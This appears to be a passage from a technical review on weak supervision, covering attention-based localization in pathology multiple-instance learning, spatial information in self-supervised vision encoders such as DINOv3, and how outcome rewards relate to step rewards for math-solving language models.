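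The last five methods use transformers to mix information between patches. The researchers developed SmAP and SmTAP themselves. The 0.884 for DTFD-MIL is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 0.984.

CAMIL was the best method at diagnosing CAMELYON16 slides, but it ranked patches less well than basic attention pooling. TransMIL's diagnoses were almost as good, yet its F1 on patches was only 0.127. This score is low partly because tumour is rare in this collection. Suppose 100 of a slide's 10,000 patches show tumour, and a model marks 80 of them along with 5% of the healthy patches. It then has 495 false alarms and an F1 of 0.24, although both error rates look moderate.

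Histograms of the attention values show that the methods fail in different ways. TransMIL and GTP gave low attention to tumour and healthy patches alike. CAMIL gave high attention to tumour patches but also medium to high attention to healthy ones. CLAM and DSMIL gave little attention to most healthy patches, but their values for tumour patches varied widely. Castro-Macías and colleagues point out that CAMIL uses information about neighbouring patches to make its slide prediction but not to compute its attention values.

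A second laboratory found the same weakness in TransMIL, using a different encoder and smaller patches (Li and Su, 2026, *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*). TransMIL had a Dice score of 0.103, compared with 0.412 for basic attention pooling. Dice has the same formula as F1, but the table gives attention pooling 0.766, so the absolute numbers depend heavily on the set-up. Li and Su chose each method's threshold using the outlines of validation slides, so these scores needed some location labels.

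Finding a few tumour patches is much easier than outlining the tumour. Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, checked only the 20 patches per slide that their model ranked highest. Of these patches, 87.1% lay inside the tumour on CAMELYON16 and 85.3% on PANDA. In bird classifiers, too, the peak of a map was more accurate than its outline.

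### Asking for smooth maps

Tumour patches usually lie next to other tumour patches. The slide labels don't contain this information, so Castro-Macías and colleagues built it into the model. Their smoothing step takes values uᵢ for the patches and replaces them with the values gᵢ that minimize

α Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + (1 − α) Σ (uᵢ − gᵢ)².

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches and penalizes differences between them. The second keeps the new values close to the old ones. With α = 0.5 and three patches in a row, the values 0, 1, 0 become 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, while 1, 0, 1 become 0.75, 0.5, 0.75. This step fills in gaps in a tumour and weakens isolated false positives, but would also weaken the signal from a metastasis that fills only one patch.

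SmAP is basic attention pooling with this step added. On CAMELYON16, its patch AUROC was 0.960, compared with 0.819 without smoothing, and its slide AUROC was also slightly higher. Adding the step to DSMIL raised patch AUROC from 0.760 to 0.960. Smoothing didn't help on a third collection, of 1,150 head CT scans, where the AUROC for single slices was 0.798 with it and 0.806 without. The researchers suspect that neighbours matter less there because the slices of a scan form a simple chain.

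In these experiments, how the preference for smoothness entered training mattered more than how smooth the final attention map was. By default, SmAP smooths the patches' features before computing attention. When the researchers smoothed the attention values directly, the CAMELYON16 maps became even smoother, but patch AUROC stayed at 0.819. A third approach, which left the architecture unchanged and penalized uneven attention during training, reached 0.979.

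The four transformer versions are an unusually clear example of slide labels leaving localization undetermined. They applied smoothing after the transformer, in the attention step, in both places or in neither. Slide AUROC on CAMELYON16 was between 0.984 and 0.986 for all four, while patch AUROC ranged from 0.754 to 0.915. Someone with only slide labels would have had no reason to choose the version with the highest patch AUROC.

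In a follow-up, *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging*, Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2025) gave each patch a mean attention value and a variance. With basic attention pooling, slide AUROC on CAMELYON16 rose from 0.975 to 0.979, and AUROC on the CT scans rose from 0.879 to 0.902. With a transformer, the method brought no consistent gain. In several example images, patches with wrong attention values also had high variance, which a pathologist could use to decide which values not to trust. The researchers say the method doesn't solve the localization problem.

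Their two papers also show how fragile such comparisons are. IIBMIL, which has to identify positive patches during training, had a slide AUROC of 0.974 on CAMELYON16 in the first paper and 0.453 in the second, although both papers used the same type of encoder with the same kind of pretraining.

### Shuffling the tissue

In CAMELYON16, one patch of tumour is enough to make a slide positive. Other diagnoses depend on how tissue is arranged. For example, pathologists grade prostate cancer partly by whether its cells still form separate glands. Li and Su asked whether models trained on such labels use the arrangement of patches.

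They kept every patch's features and randomly shuffled the patches' positions on the slide. A shuffled slide contains the same tissue, but neighbouring patches no longer come from adjacent areas. The table gives slide AUROC before and after shuffling. BRACS contains breast lesions in seven categories, and the lung slides show two cancer subtypes.

| Model | BRACS | PANDA | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
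| Attention MIL | 0.881 → 0.881 | 0.931 → 0.930 | 0.957 → 0.957 |
| DSMIL | 0.805 → 0.805 | 0.933 → 0.933 | 0.958 → 0.958 |
| TransMIL | 0.845 → 0.843 | 0.929 → 0.927 | 0.969 → 0.968 |
| ResTopoMIL | 0.901 → 0.835 | 0.943 → 0.905 | 0.975 → 0.961 |

Li and Su call the lack of response "spatial blindness". It is expected for attention MIL and DSMIL, because neither uses patch positions. The TransMIL result is more informative, because TransMIL has a component for encoding position and still lost at most 0.0025.

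If a model scores equally well on shuffled slides, it can predict the slide labels that accurately without using spatial arrangement. The training objective then rewards learning spatial structure only as far as it improves predictions further, and that improvement seems to be small. ResTopoMIL, which Li and Su designed to use arrangement, beat attention MIL by 0.012 on PANDA and by 0.020 on BRACS. On lung cancer, another model did as well as ResTopoMIL without its special training.

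Shuffling removes only the arrangement of whole patches. Each patch is 256 pixels wide, roughly an eighth of a millimetre, so it can still show how cells are arranged within a small area. A model unaffected by shuffling may therefore still recognize parts of glands.

According to Li and Su, models fail to learn how tissues are arranged because of the order in which they learn. Once a model can predict a slide's label from its mix of tissues, little gradient remains for learning their arrangement. Similarly, a classifier that already recognizes a duck by its head gets little gradient for learning about the body.

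ResTopoMIL therefore learns in two stages. The first network learns to predict the diagnosis from the proportions of different kinds of patch, and is then frozen. A second network, which combines each patch with its neighbours, learns to correct the remaining errors. An additional loss term requires the second network's features to change when the patches' positions are shuffled.

On PANDA, training both parts together gave an AUROC of 0.930, and training in two stages with the additional term gave 0.943. Two stages without the term gave only 0.915, so freezing the first part isn't enough. The term also trains the model to react to shuffled positions, so a drop in accuracy on the shuffling test doesn't prove that the model uses the structures a pathologist would. The higher accuracy on intact slides is better evidence that the model learned something useful from the arrangement.

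Li and Su built an artificial task in which only the arrangement of digits could explain the labels. Each bag held 50 handwritten digits at random positions in a square, with one each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and 45 even digits. A bag was positive if its five odd digits lay close together. TransMIL scored 0.532 on this task, close to guessing, but 0.995 when the label depended on whether a 9 was present. ResTopoMIL scored 0.987 on the arrangement task, but 0.684 when its two parts were trained together.

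The digits alone carry no information about the label here, so TransMIL can't have failed because it found an easier way to predict the label. It failed to find a solution that the objective required. A model can therefore lack spatial structure either because it can predict the labels without it or because training fails to produce it, and both may contribute to the results on real slides.

### Attention weights and contributions

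Even an accurate attention map doesn't show how much each patch contributed to the diagnosis. If a linear classifier scores a slide with three patches, the slide's score is the average of the patches' scores, weighted by attention.

| Patch | Attention weight | Patch score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.1 | −5 | −0.5 |

The slide's score is 0.7. Patch A has most of the attention but adds nothing to the sum, while C counts against the diagnosis, which its positive weight doesn't show. Removing a patch gives a different measure of its effect, because the remaining weights increase so that they add up to 1 again. Without A, the score rises to 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 5 = 1.75. A's own term in the sum was zero, but its share of the attention diluted the evidence from B.

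With a nonlinear classifier, there is no unique way to divide the score among the patches. Sun and colleagues point out that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially in such models. Their model avoids the problem by basing its prediction on a linear sum. It uses attention to select a fixed number of patches, measures how well each one matches written descriptions of tissue, such as "fibrous tissue", and adds up these matches with learned weights. Each term in the sum is an exact contribution to the final score. The patches left out contribute nothing directly, though they compete for selection. The model's AUROC and accuracy were above 0.9 on both CAMELYON16 and PANDA.

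In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) test whether a patch with high attention differs from normal tissue by more than chance. For each such patch, they find the three most similar patches from a set of normal slides and take the most central of the three as a reference. They then measure the distance T between the features of the patch and those of its reference.

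An ordinary significance test would go wrong because the data determined which patches to compare. Choosing patches for their unusually high attention tends to make T larger than chance would, and choosing a similar reference tends to make it smaller. In simulations with a very strict attention threshold, the ordinary test produced far more than the intended 5% of false positives. Selective inference corrects for this by considering only those outcomes in which the procedure would have chosen the same pair. Leaving out some technical conditions, its p-value is

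p = P(T ≥ observed distance | same patch and reference selected),

calculated on the assumption that the two patches differ only by random noise.

On CAMELYON16, the test found a significant difference for 57.0% of 1,962 high-attention patches from slides with tumour. On normal slides, the figure was 3.7% of 297 patches, close to the intended 5%. With a simpler correction for multiple comparisons, the figure for tumour slides was 11.7%. The test set had nine tumour slides, all from one hospital and all with large metastases.

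A significant result means that the patch differs from similar normal tissue. A tumour could cause this, but so could unusual staining. The test doesn't measure whether the patch affected the diagnosis, and a non-significant result doesn't show that a patch is healthy.

### The encoder's share

Since the slide labels aren't used to train the encoder, some of what looks like learned localization may come from the encoder's earlier training. Castro-Macías and colleagues provide partial evidence on this by repeating their CAMELYON16 experiment with two encoders of the same architecture. One was trained on ImageNet's everyday photos, and the other was trained without labels on a large collection of tissue patches. The table gives AUROC for some of the methods.

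| Method | Slides, photo encoder | Slides, tissue encoder | Patches, photo encoder | Patches, tissue encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention MIL | 0.752 | 0.956 | 0.806 | 0.816 |
| CLAM | 0.775 | 0.960 | 0.559 | 0.849 |
| SmAP | 0.777 | 0.976 | 0.854 | 0.961 |
| TransMIL | 0.791 | 0.973 | 0.844 | 0.781 |
| CAMIL | 0.738 | 0.984 | 0.964 | 0.742 |

The tissue encoder improved slide predictions for 12 of the 13 methods in the full comparison, often by about 0.2, which is far more than most pooling methods differ from each other when they use the same encoder. It improved patch ranking for seven methods and worsened it for six. Some of these changes are small compared with the variation between training runs, but CAMIL's is not. CAMIL ranked tumour patches very well but diagnosed slides poorly with the photo encoder, and the reverse was true with the tissue encoder.

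This odd combination may arise because large tumours supply most of the tumour patches. If patches from all slides are ranked together, a model that recognizes only large tumours can have a high patch AUROC. But in the slide AUROC, a slide with a tiny metastasis counts as much as one full of tumour.

The comparison shows that the encoder matters a great deal, but it can't separate the encoder's effect from that of the slide labels, because every model also trained on the correct labels. A direct test would keep the encoder and either replace the slide labels with random ones or score patches without any slide labels.

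The selective-inference test comes closer to isolating the encoder. On CAMELYON16, Hashimoto and colleagues calculated distances from the frozen encoder's features, without using the layers trained on slide labels. The slide labels influenced which patches the test examined, but the encoder's features alone distinguished more than half of those patches from similar normal tissue.

In Sun and colleagues' model, the encoder supplies even more. It learned from pairs of tissue images and captions, so it can compare a patch with a written description before any training on slides. It sometimes makes mistakes, such as matching patches of fat cells with "fibrous tissue". To remove mismatched descriptions, a pathologist checked the best matches among 50,000 patches, which the researchers had taken from inside the tumour outlines on the training slides. The model is "label-free" in the sense that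 nobody had to label patches with concepts, but its knowledge of tissue comes from captions, a pathologist and tumour outlines as well as from the slide labels.

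## Spatial abilities of pretrained vision and vision-language models

Most vision systems, including those in digital pathology, now start from a pretrained encoder. The usual training objectives don't specify where objects are, yet simple readouts can often recover positions and outlines from the encoder's features. How much of this spatial information the features contain depends heavily on the objective, and it can decline during long training while standard test scores keep improving.

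### Position in networks that name objects

By 2016, neuroscientists had evidence that a network trained only to name objects can still represent their positions, even though an object's category doesn't depend on where it is. Simple readouts of position and size worked best on the last hidden layer of such a network. The same pattern appears in monkeys, where a late stage of the visual pathway associated with object recognition represents an object's position and size more explicitly than earlier stages do.

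In *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how much the training target affects the features a network learns. They rendered 1.3 million images from 117 categories, each with one object at a random position and angle against a random background. They trained convolutional networks of the same design on these images to predict the object's category, its distance from the camera, its position in the image or its rotation. The networks learned very similar features up to the middle layers. In these layers, networks with different targets often differed no more than networks with the same target and different random seeds. Clear differences appeared only in the last few layers.

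Variety in the images explains part of this similarity. Xie and colleagues trained networks to estimate distance and found that a linear readout recovered the object's category better from the middle layers when the training images covered all 117 categories instead of one. They also found that, for networks trained to identify categories, varying the object's position instead of always centring it made its position easier to decode from the middle layers but harder from the last two.

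The gain in the middle layers is partly expected, because a network that has seen only centred objects may handle any off-centre object badly. The loss in the last two layers is more informative. One of these layers averages each feature map over the whole image, as in CAM, but networks with the same layer can learn to predict position when that is their target, so the averaging alone does not explain the loss. Category training therefore seems to produce position information in the middle layers and then remove much of it before the output.

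### Learning from two views of one photo

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron et al., 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a vision transformer without labels through self-distillation. In this method, a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. The transformer has a vector for each image patch and a class token, which is a vector that gathers information from the patches through attention and represents the whole image.

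Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, set out the procedure formally. One training step works as follows:

1. The software cuts several crops from a photo, some large and some small, and alters them in other ways, such as changing their colours.
2. The network being trained, called the student, processes all the crops. The copy, called the teacher, processes only the large ones.
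3. Each network converts its class token into K scores and then into K proportions that add up to 1. Nobody assigns a meaning to these K outputs.
4. The loss compares the teacher's proportions q for a large crop with the student's proportions p for another crop of the same photo: H(q, p) = −Σ qₖ ln pₖ.
5. The gradient changes only the student. The teacher's parameters then move slightly towards the student's: θ(teacher) ← μ θ(teacher) + (1 − μ) θ(student), with μ close to 1.

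The two networks could agree perfectly by giving every photo the same output, so the original method adjusts the teacher's scores in two ways. Centering subtracts a running average, which prevents one output from dominating for all photos. Sharpening divides the scores by a small number, which prevents all K proportions from becoming equal. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give proportions of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing the scores by 0.5 first changes the proportions to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Caron and colleagues also stress the importance of the slowly changing teacher, the mix of crop sizes and small patches.

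### Attention in the shape of objects

This loss doesn't refer to objects, but the class token's attention often follows their outlines. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review, describes a comparison on Pascal images in which researchers thresholded the attention to produce masks. The average intersection-over-union with the true object masks was 45.9% for DINO and 27.3% for a vision transformer trained on class labels.

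Matching outputs across crops could favour such attention because the same object tends to appear in more than one crop. Suppose a large crop shows a dog in a park and a small one shows only its hind legs. The student has to match the teacher's output for the whole scene using only the legs. Features that identify the dog from any of its parts help with this, while features of a bench that appears in only one crop do not. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar explanation but says that it needs further analysis.

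The explanation can't be complete, because the grass in the park may appear in even more crops than the dog. A network could match many crops by recognizing the grass, just as a classifier can recognize trains by their rails. The choice of training photos and how they are cropped must also affect whether attention settles on the dog.

### When image scores rise and patch features decline

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled this approach up to a model with 6.7 billion parameters and a main training set of about 1.7 billion images. Like DINOv2, the model also trains on single patches, using a loss called iBOT. The student has to predict the teacher's outputs for patches hidden from it, while the teacher sees the complete crop. A small third term in the objective spreads the features of different images apart.

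During training, the researchers regularly fitted two linear readouts. One used the class token to classify ImageNet photos, and its accuracy rose throughout. The other used the patch features to segment Pascal photos, assigning a class to every part of the image. Its performance declined after about 200,000 training steps and eventually fell below its early level. A smaller model with about a billion parameters also got worse at segmentation.

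The similarities between patches changed over the same period. At 200,000 steps, the patches most similar to a chosen patch formed a clear, compact region. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches had become similar to it. Patch features also grew more similar to the class token, so they contained less information specific to their location.

Localization also peaked early in bird classifiers while classification kept improving, but those models were trained only with image labels. DINOv3 lost spatial detail even though its training included a loss on individual patches. One likely reason is that the iBOT targets come from the teacher, whose weights track the student's. If the student's patch features drift, the targets eventually drift with them. Siméoni and colleagues describe the balance between the image-level and patch-level losses as unstable, with the image-level features gradually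 dominating.

### Anchoring the similarities between patches

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the student with an earlier version of the model, called the Gram teacher. Let X_S be a table of the student's features for one image, with one row per patch and each row scaled to length 1. Multiplying the table by its transpose gives the similarity between every pair of patches. With X_G as the same table for the Gram teacher, the added loss is

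L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of similarities.

An invented example with three patches and two features shows what this loss allows:

| Model | Dog's head | Dog's back | Grass | Gram loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram teacher | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | |
| Student A | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Student B | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.04 |

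Student A has changed every feature but still groups the two dog patches together, so its loss is zero. Student B keeps the teacher's features for the head but groups the dog's back with the grass. The features can therefore change without affecting the loss as long as the grouping stays the same.

Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after a million training steps, and segmentation improved markedly within the next 10,000. Every 10,000 steps, they replaced the Gram teacher with the current main teacher. Results improved further when they ran the Gram teacher on images at twice the normal resolution and then shrank its feature maps to the usual size. The table compares Gram teachers. Segmentation is the average intersection-over-union on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlined objects, and a lower depth error is better.

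| Gram teacher | Resolution | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| From step 200,000 | normal | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| From step 200,000 | double | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| From step 100,000 | double | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Segmentation gained up to 5.4 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 0.3. A Gram teacher from step 1,000,000 gave worse results because its patch similarities had already degraded.

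After the Gram loss was added, the iBOT loss fell faster and the DINO loss barely changed. This suggests that the original objective allowed the degraded features but did not favour them, even though training drifted towards them. The evidence is indirect, since the iBOT targets change along with the teacher, and more consistent patches may be easier to predict.

The Gram loss uses no location labels, but the researchers knew that an early checkpoint would make a good anchor because they had measured segmentation during training. They needed little information to choose one, since the checkpoints from steps 100,000 and 200,000 worked equally well.

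With a linear readout, the finished model scored 55.9 on ADE20K, compared with 49.5 for DINOv2 and 42.7 for Web-DINO, another attempt to scale DINO to 7 billion parameters. But the ranking depends on the readout. When Siméoni and colleagues used an algorithm that finds objects by grouping similar patches, without training on outlines, DINOv2 did poorly and the original DINO did well. They attribute this partly to artifacts in DINOv2's feature maps, which a trained linear readout can apparently compensate for.

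### Tests of patch losses and anchoring in 2026

Researchers have since applied Gram anchoring to images other than everyday photos. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for tissue images, uses it for a further 20,000 training steps, with an anchor taken from before its patch features began to degrade.

Weng and colleagues tested the patch loss and the anchor more systematically. They trained vision transformers of four sizes on ImageNet with and without iBOT, keeping all other settings the same. Adding iBOT improved classification, segmentation and object detection at every size. They also cropped a region covering a tenth of an image, enlarged it, matched each of its patches to the most similar patch in the original, and checked whether that patch came from the correct region. iBOT lowered matching accuracy by about 12 and 17 percentage points in the two smaller models. In the two larger ones, it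 raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points but made colour and texture harder to decode from the last layer.

A loss on every patch can make patches harder to tell apart. Its targets are a teacher model's learned outputs instead of pixels, so if the teacher gives similar outputs for all parts of a building, the loss does little to train the student to distinguish a window from the wall. In one of the smaller models, iBOT made the features of more of the building similar to those of a window. Segmentation scores can hide this change because the labels often mark the whole building as one region.

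Weng and colleagues then added Gram anchoring for the last 40 of 300 epochs. In the second-smallest model, matching accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.1% with an anchor from the model's own earlier training, and to 40.8% with an anchor from a model trained without iBOT. In the next larger model, neither anchor consistently improved matching, and the standard anchor improved segmentation but worsened the tracking of objects in videos. The researchers attribute this to the anchor preserving whatever similarities its teacher has, including the teacher's weaknesses. These models were much smaller than DINOv3 and trained on far less data, so the mixed results don't contradict the large gains in that model, but they do show that anchoring doesn't always restore lost spatial detail.

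### Which patches belong to the same object

Segmentation mainly tests whether a patch's features reveal its class. Li and colleagues asked whether they also reveal which patches belong to the same object, a property known as object binding. Their probe takes the features x and y of two patches and estimates

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The probe learns W and b from the object outlines in ADE20K, while the vision transformer stays unchanged. Always answering "different objects" would be correct for 72.6% of the pairs.

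| Model, all of similar size | Training objective | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | match crops and predict hidden patch outputs | 90.2% |
| Supervised | predict class labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches | 76.3% |

MAE scores barely above the baseline, even though filling in missing parts of an image might seem to require knowing where objects end. The other three objectives all encourage features that stay the same when an object's appearance changes. This fits the results, but the models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The supervised model's score shows that training on class labels can produce considerable information about object boundaries, even though DINO had a large lead when researchers used attention as the readout.

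A probe that first assigned each patch to a class and then compared the classes did worse than the pairwise probe, so the features must contain more than class information. To identify the additional information, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe could largely separate the identical cars, but in later layers it increasingly treated them as one object. A transformer can distinguish identical patches only by using information about their positions. A separate probe found that position became harder to decode near the end of the network. The networks that Xie and colleagues trained on categories also lost position information in their last layers.

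Li and colleagues then took the part of each patch's vector at layer 18 that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches. Segmentation into classes fell from 44.1% to 39.2%, segmentation into individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the DINO loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. The output therefore depends on something in this part of the features, but it isn't clear that this is object binding, because shuffling any substantial part might raise the loss. Shuffling a random part of the same size would be a useful control.

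### How binding changes with distance

A high average score can come mostly from easy pairs, since two random patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer changes with distance. For patches of the same object that are d patches apart, the probability of "same object" approximately follows

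P(d) = a · e^(−d/λ) + c.

On COCO, another collection of outlined objects, DINOv3 had λ ≈ 5.5 and c ≈ 0.43, so the part of the probability above 0.43 halves about every four patches. The measured probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

The study reproduces the main differences between objectives. The probe's AUROC was 0.85 for CLIP and 0.54 for MAE, which is close to guessing. Binding failed more often in large objects. On ADE20K, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects covering 64 or more. The probe also separated two objects of the same class less reliably than two of different classes, with a gap of 12 to 14 percentage points in DINOv2 and DINOv3. The gap was only 5 to 6 points for plain feature similarity, so the probe's errors aren't just a result of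 objects of one class looking alike.

Singal attributes the decline with distance to the features, because it appears with three kinds of probe. But all three learned from the same sort of pairs, in which patches of one object tend to be closer together than patches of different objects. A probe that can decode position from the features could have learned to treat nearness as evidence that two patches belong to the same object. Training it on pairs matched for distance would test this. The value of c, a 43% chance of linking distant patches of one object, is evidence of binding only if the chance is lower for equally distant patches of different objects.

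### Locations inside language models

A vision-language model feeds the patch features from an image encoder into a language model, which processes them together with words. The usual objective is to predict each word of a text from the image and the preceding words, so the loss for one word is

−ln P(word | image, preceding words).

This loss doesn't score locations, but predicting the right word can require finding the right patches. To complete "the cup next to the plate is" with a colour, the model needs information from the patches showing that cup.

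Each layer of such a model has many attention heads, and each head computes its own weights over the patches. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that a few of these heads consistently attend to the region a phrase refers to, whatever the image. Combining the attention maps of these localization heads gives a box or mask for the object without further training. The usual ways of using attention maps had struggled to pinpoint objects. Averaging over all heads would explain this failure, because if three heads in a thousand attend to the object, their maps contribute only 0.3% of the average.

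Someone still has to identify the useful heads, which adds information that the training objective didn't provide. The maps alone also don't show that the model's answers depend on these heads. Showing that would take an intervention, such as disabling them. A text objective may also include location labels that are easy to miss. If the training texts give the coordinates of objects as numbers, the model has learned from bounding boxes.

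A vision-language model doesn't necessarily use the spatial information in its encoder when it answers. Li and colleagues could decode from CLIP which patches belong together, but they also cite research showing that vision-language models struggle when several objects combine similar features in different ways, as when telling a red cube and a blue ball from a blue cube and a red ball. This contrast suggests that some models fail to use what their encoders contain, but the evidence is indirect because the probe and the vision-language models were tested on different tasks. A direct test would apply the probe to a vision-language model's own encoder, using images that the model gets wrong.

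In other cases, the encoder itself may be the weak point. Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder, two strong encoders trained to match images with captions. On ADE20K, DINOv3 scored 55.9, SigLIP 2 42.7 and the Perception Encoder 38.9. In a test of matching the same point on an object across different views, DINOv3's features found 64.4% of the matches, SigLIP 2's 49.4% and the Perception Encoder's 39.9%. To connect DINOv3 to language, the researchers kept the encoder frozen and trained a text model and two small additional vision layers to match captions to images. Representing each image by both its class token and the average of its patch features improved results on tasks that need spatial detail.

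## Rewards for final answers and the quality of single steps

Language models that solve mathematics problems also learn from labels on whole solutions. The model writes a solution in steps, and a program scores it by checking only the final answer. This score is called the outcome reward. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce solutions with a high reward. A step label records whether a single step is sound, and it takes much more work to produce because someone has to read the solution.

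### Solutions as bags of steps

If a solution is treated as a bag and its steps as instances, the standard multiple-instance rule fits best when "positive" means faulty, so that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is faulty. Under this rule, a right answer implies that no step is faulty, but a wrong answer doesn't identify which steps are.

Real solutions break this rule, because two mistakes can cancel out and a model can guess the answer. Steps also depend on earlier ones, so if a model miscopies an equation and then solves the miscopied version correctly, it is unclear whether the later steps count as correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling only the position of the first faulty step.

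Another difference is that a language model writes the solutions it learns from, so training changes which kinds of step occur together. A photo collection stays the same during training, and its labels could separate trains from rails only if some photos showed one without the other.

Reinforcement-learning theory usually treats the outcome as a sum of rewards for single steps, so we can work out exactly what the outcome does not determine about those rewards.

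### What a total leaves open

Let s₀ be the problem, sₜ the problem together with the first t steps, and rₜ the reward for step t. Now choose any function Φ that gives a number to every partial solution, with the value 0 for the bare problem and for every finished solution. Replace each reward by

r′ₜ = rₜ + Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁).

In the sum of the new rewards, every intermediate value of Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. Only the values at the start and the end remain, and both are 0, so every solution keeps its total reward. This technique is called potential-based reward shaping, and Φ is the potential.

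Suppose a model has to solve 2(x + 3) = 10 and forgets to multiply the 3 by 2. Scoring A gives −1 to the first faulty step and 0 to all others. Scoring B adds a potential that is 1 for unfinished solutions containing an error and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Potential after the step | Scoring A | Scoring B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 2x + 3 = 10 | 1 | −1 | −1 + 1 − 0 = 0 |
| 2. 2x = 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
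| 3. x = 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Total | | −1 | −1 |

Scoring A penalizes the mistaken step, while scoring B penalizes the last step, which follows correctly from the one before. The two scorings agree on the total for every possible solution, so even unlimited outcome labels could not distinguish them.

If two ways of scoring steps give every finished solution the same total, they differ only by the changes in a potential. Let Φ(sₜ) be the difference between their running sums after t steps. Φ is 0 at the start and at the end, and its change at each step is the difference between the two scores for that step.

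The ambiguity matters for finding out which step went wrong, but not for training a model to earn a high reward, because every model earns the same average total under both ways of scoring.

### When totals are enough for training

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much more data a learner needs if it sees only totals. Their method fits a step-reward function whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, then passes its scores to any algorithm that expects step rewards. Let H be the number of steps, n the number of solutions in the data and M the number of candidate reward functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted function predicts the average reward of a policy (a rule for choosing the next step) with an error of at most the order of

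H^(3/2) · √(C · ln(M/δ) / n).

This matches known guarantees for learning from step rewards, apart from powers of H. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step supervision, up to polynomial factors.

C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes a given step in a given situation to how often that happens in the data. Suppose solutions have 20 steps with two options each, the data come from choosing at random, and the policy always takes the first option. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, C is only 2. The same ratio for whole solutions is 2²⁰, or about a million.

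The proof has to deal with errors that cancel, since the fitted function may score one step too high and a later one too low and still get the total right. When many beginnings lead to a situation that can continue in many ways, the same ending cannot cancel different accumulated errors from two common beginnings. All common routes to the situation must therefore carry nearly the same error, so the remaining error behaves like a potential. The fitted function will then still give nearly correct totals for a new policy that combines familiar beginnings and endings in unfamiliar ways. Situations where this fails must be rare in the data, and coverage ensures that they are at most C times as common under the new policy.

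The theorem therefore leaves the ambiguity between scorings A and B unresolved. It guarantees good predictions of a policy's reward, and a function can provide these even if it always attributes failure to the last step.

Its coverage condition is also hard for language models to meet. If the situation includes all the text so far, two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then essentially reduces to coverage of whole solutions, so C in the example would be about a million. Step supervision depends on C in the same way in the worst case, so the comparison between the two still holds, but neither guarantee is of much practical use.

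Step rewards can have a large advantage when a learner must collect its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a problem with only two steps in which the reward depends on d features. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d when learning from outcomes, but is on the order of d² when learning from step rewards. They also gave an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when a related measure of coverage is small.

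### Step rewards from repeated attempts

A common way to get step rewards without human labels is to let a model complete each partial solution several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Here are two invented solutions to a problem that the model solves half the time:

| Solution | Chance of success after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Sum of the chances | Changes in the chance | Sum of the changes |
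|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.8 | +0.4, 0, −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Right | 0.2, 0.3, 1 | 1.5 | −0.3, +0.1, +0.7 | +0.5 |

Adding up the chances ranks the wrong solution first, but the changes in those chances add up to the outcome minus 0.5 for both solutions, so their sum ranks the right one first. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding these changes, known as advantages, preserves the best policy whichever model completes the solutions. Rewarding the chances themselves can lead to a worse policy.

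Rewarding each step by the change in the chance of success is another case of reward shaping, with that chance as the potential. The rewards depend on the model that completes the solutions. If that model usually corrects a mistake, the faulty step receives only a small penalty.

### How far back an outcome carries information

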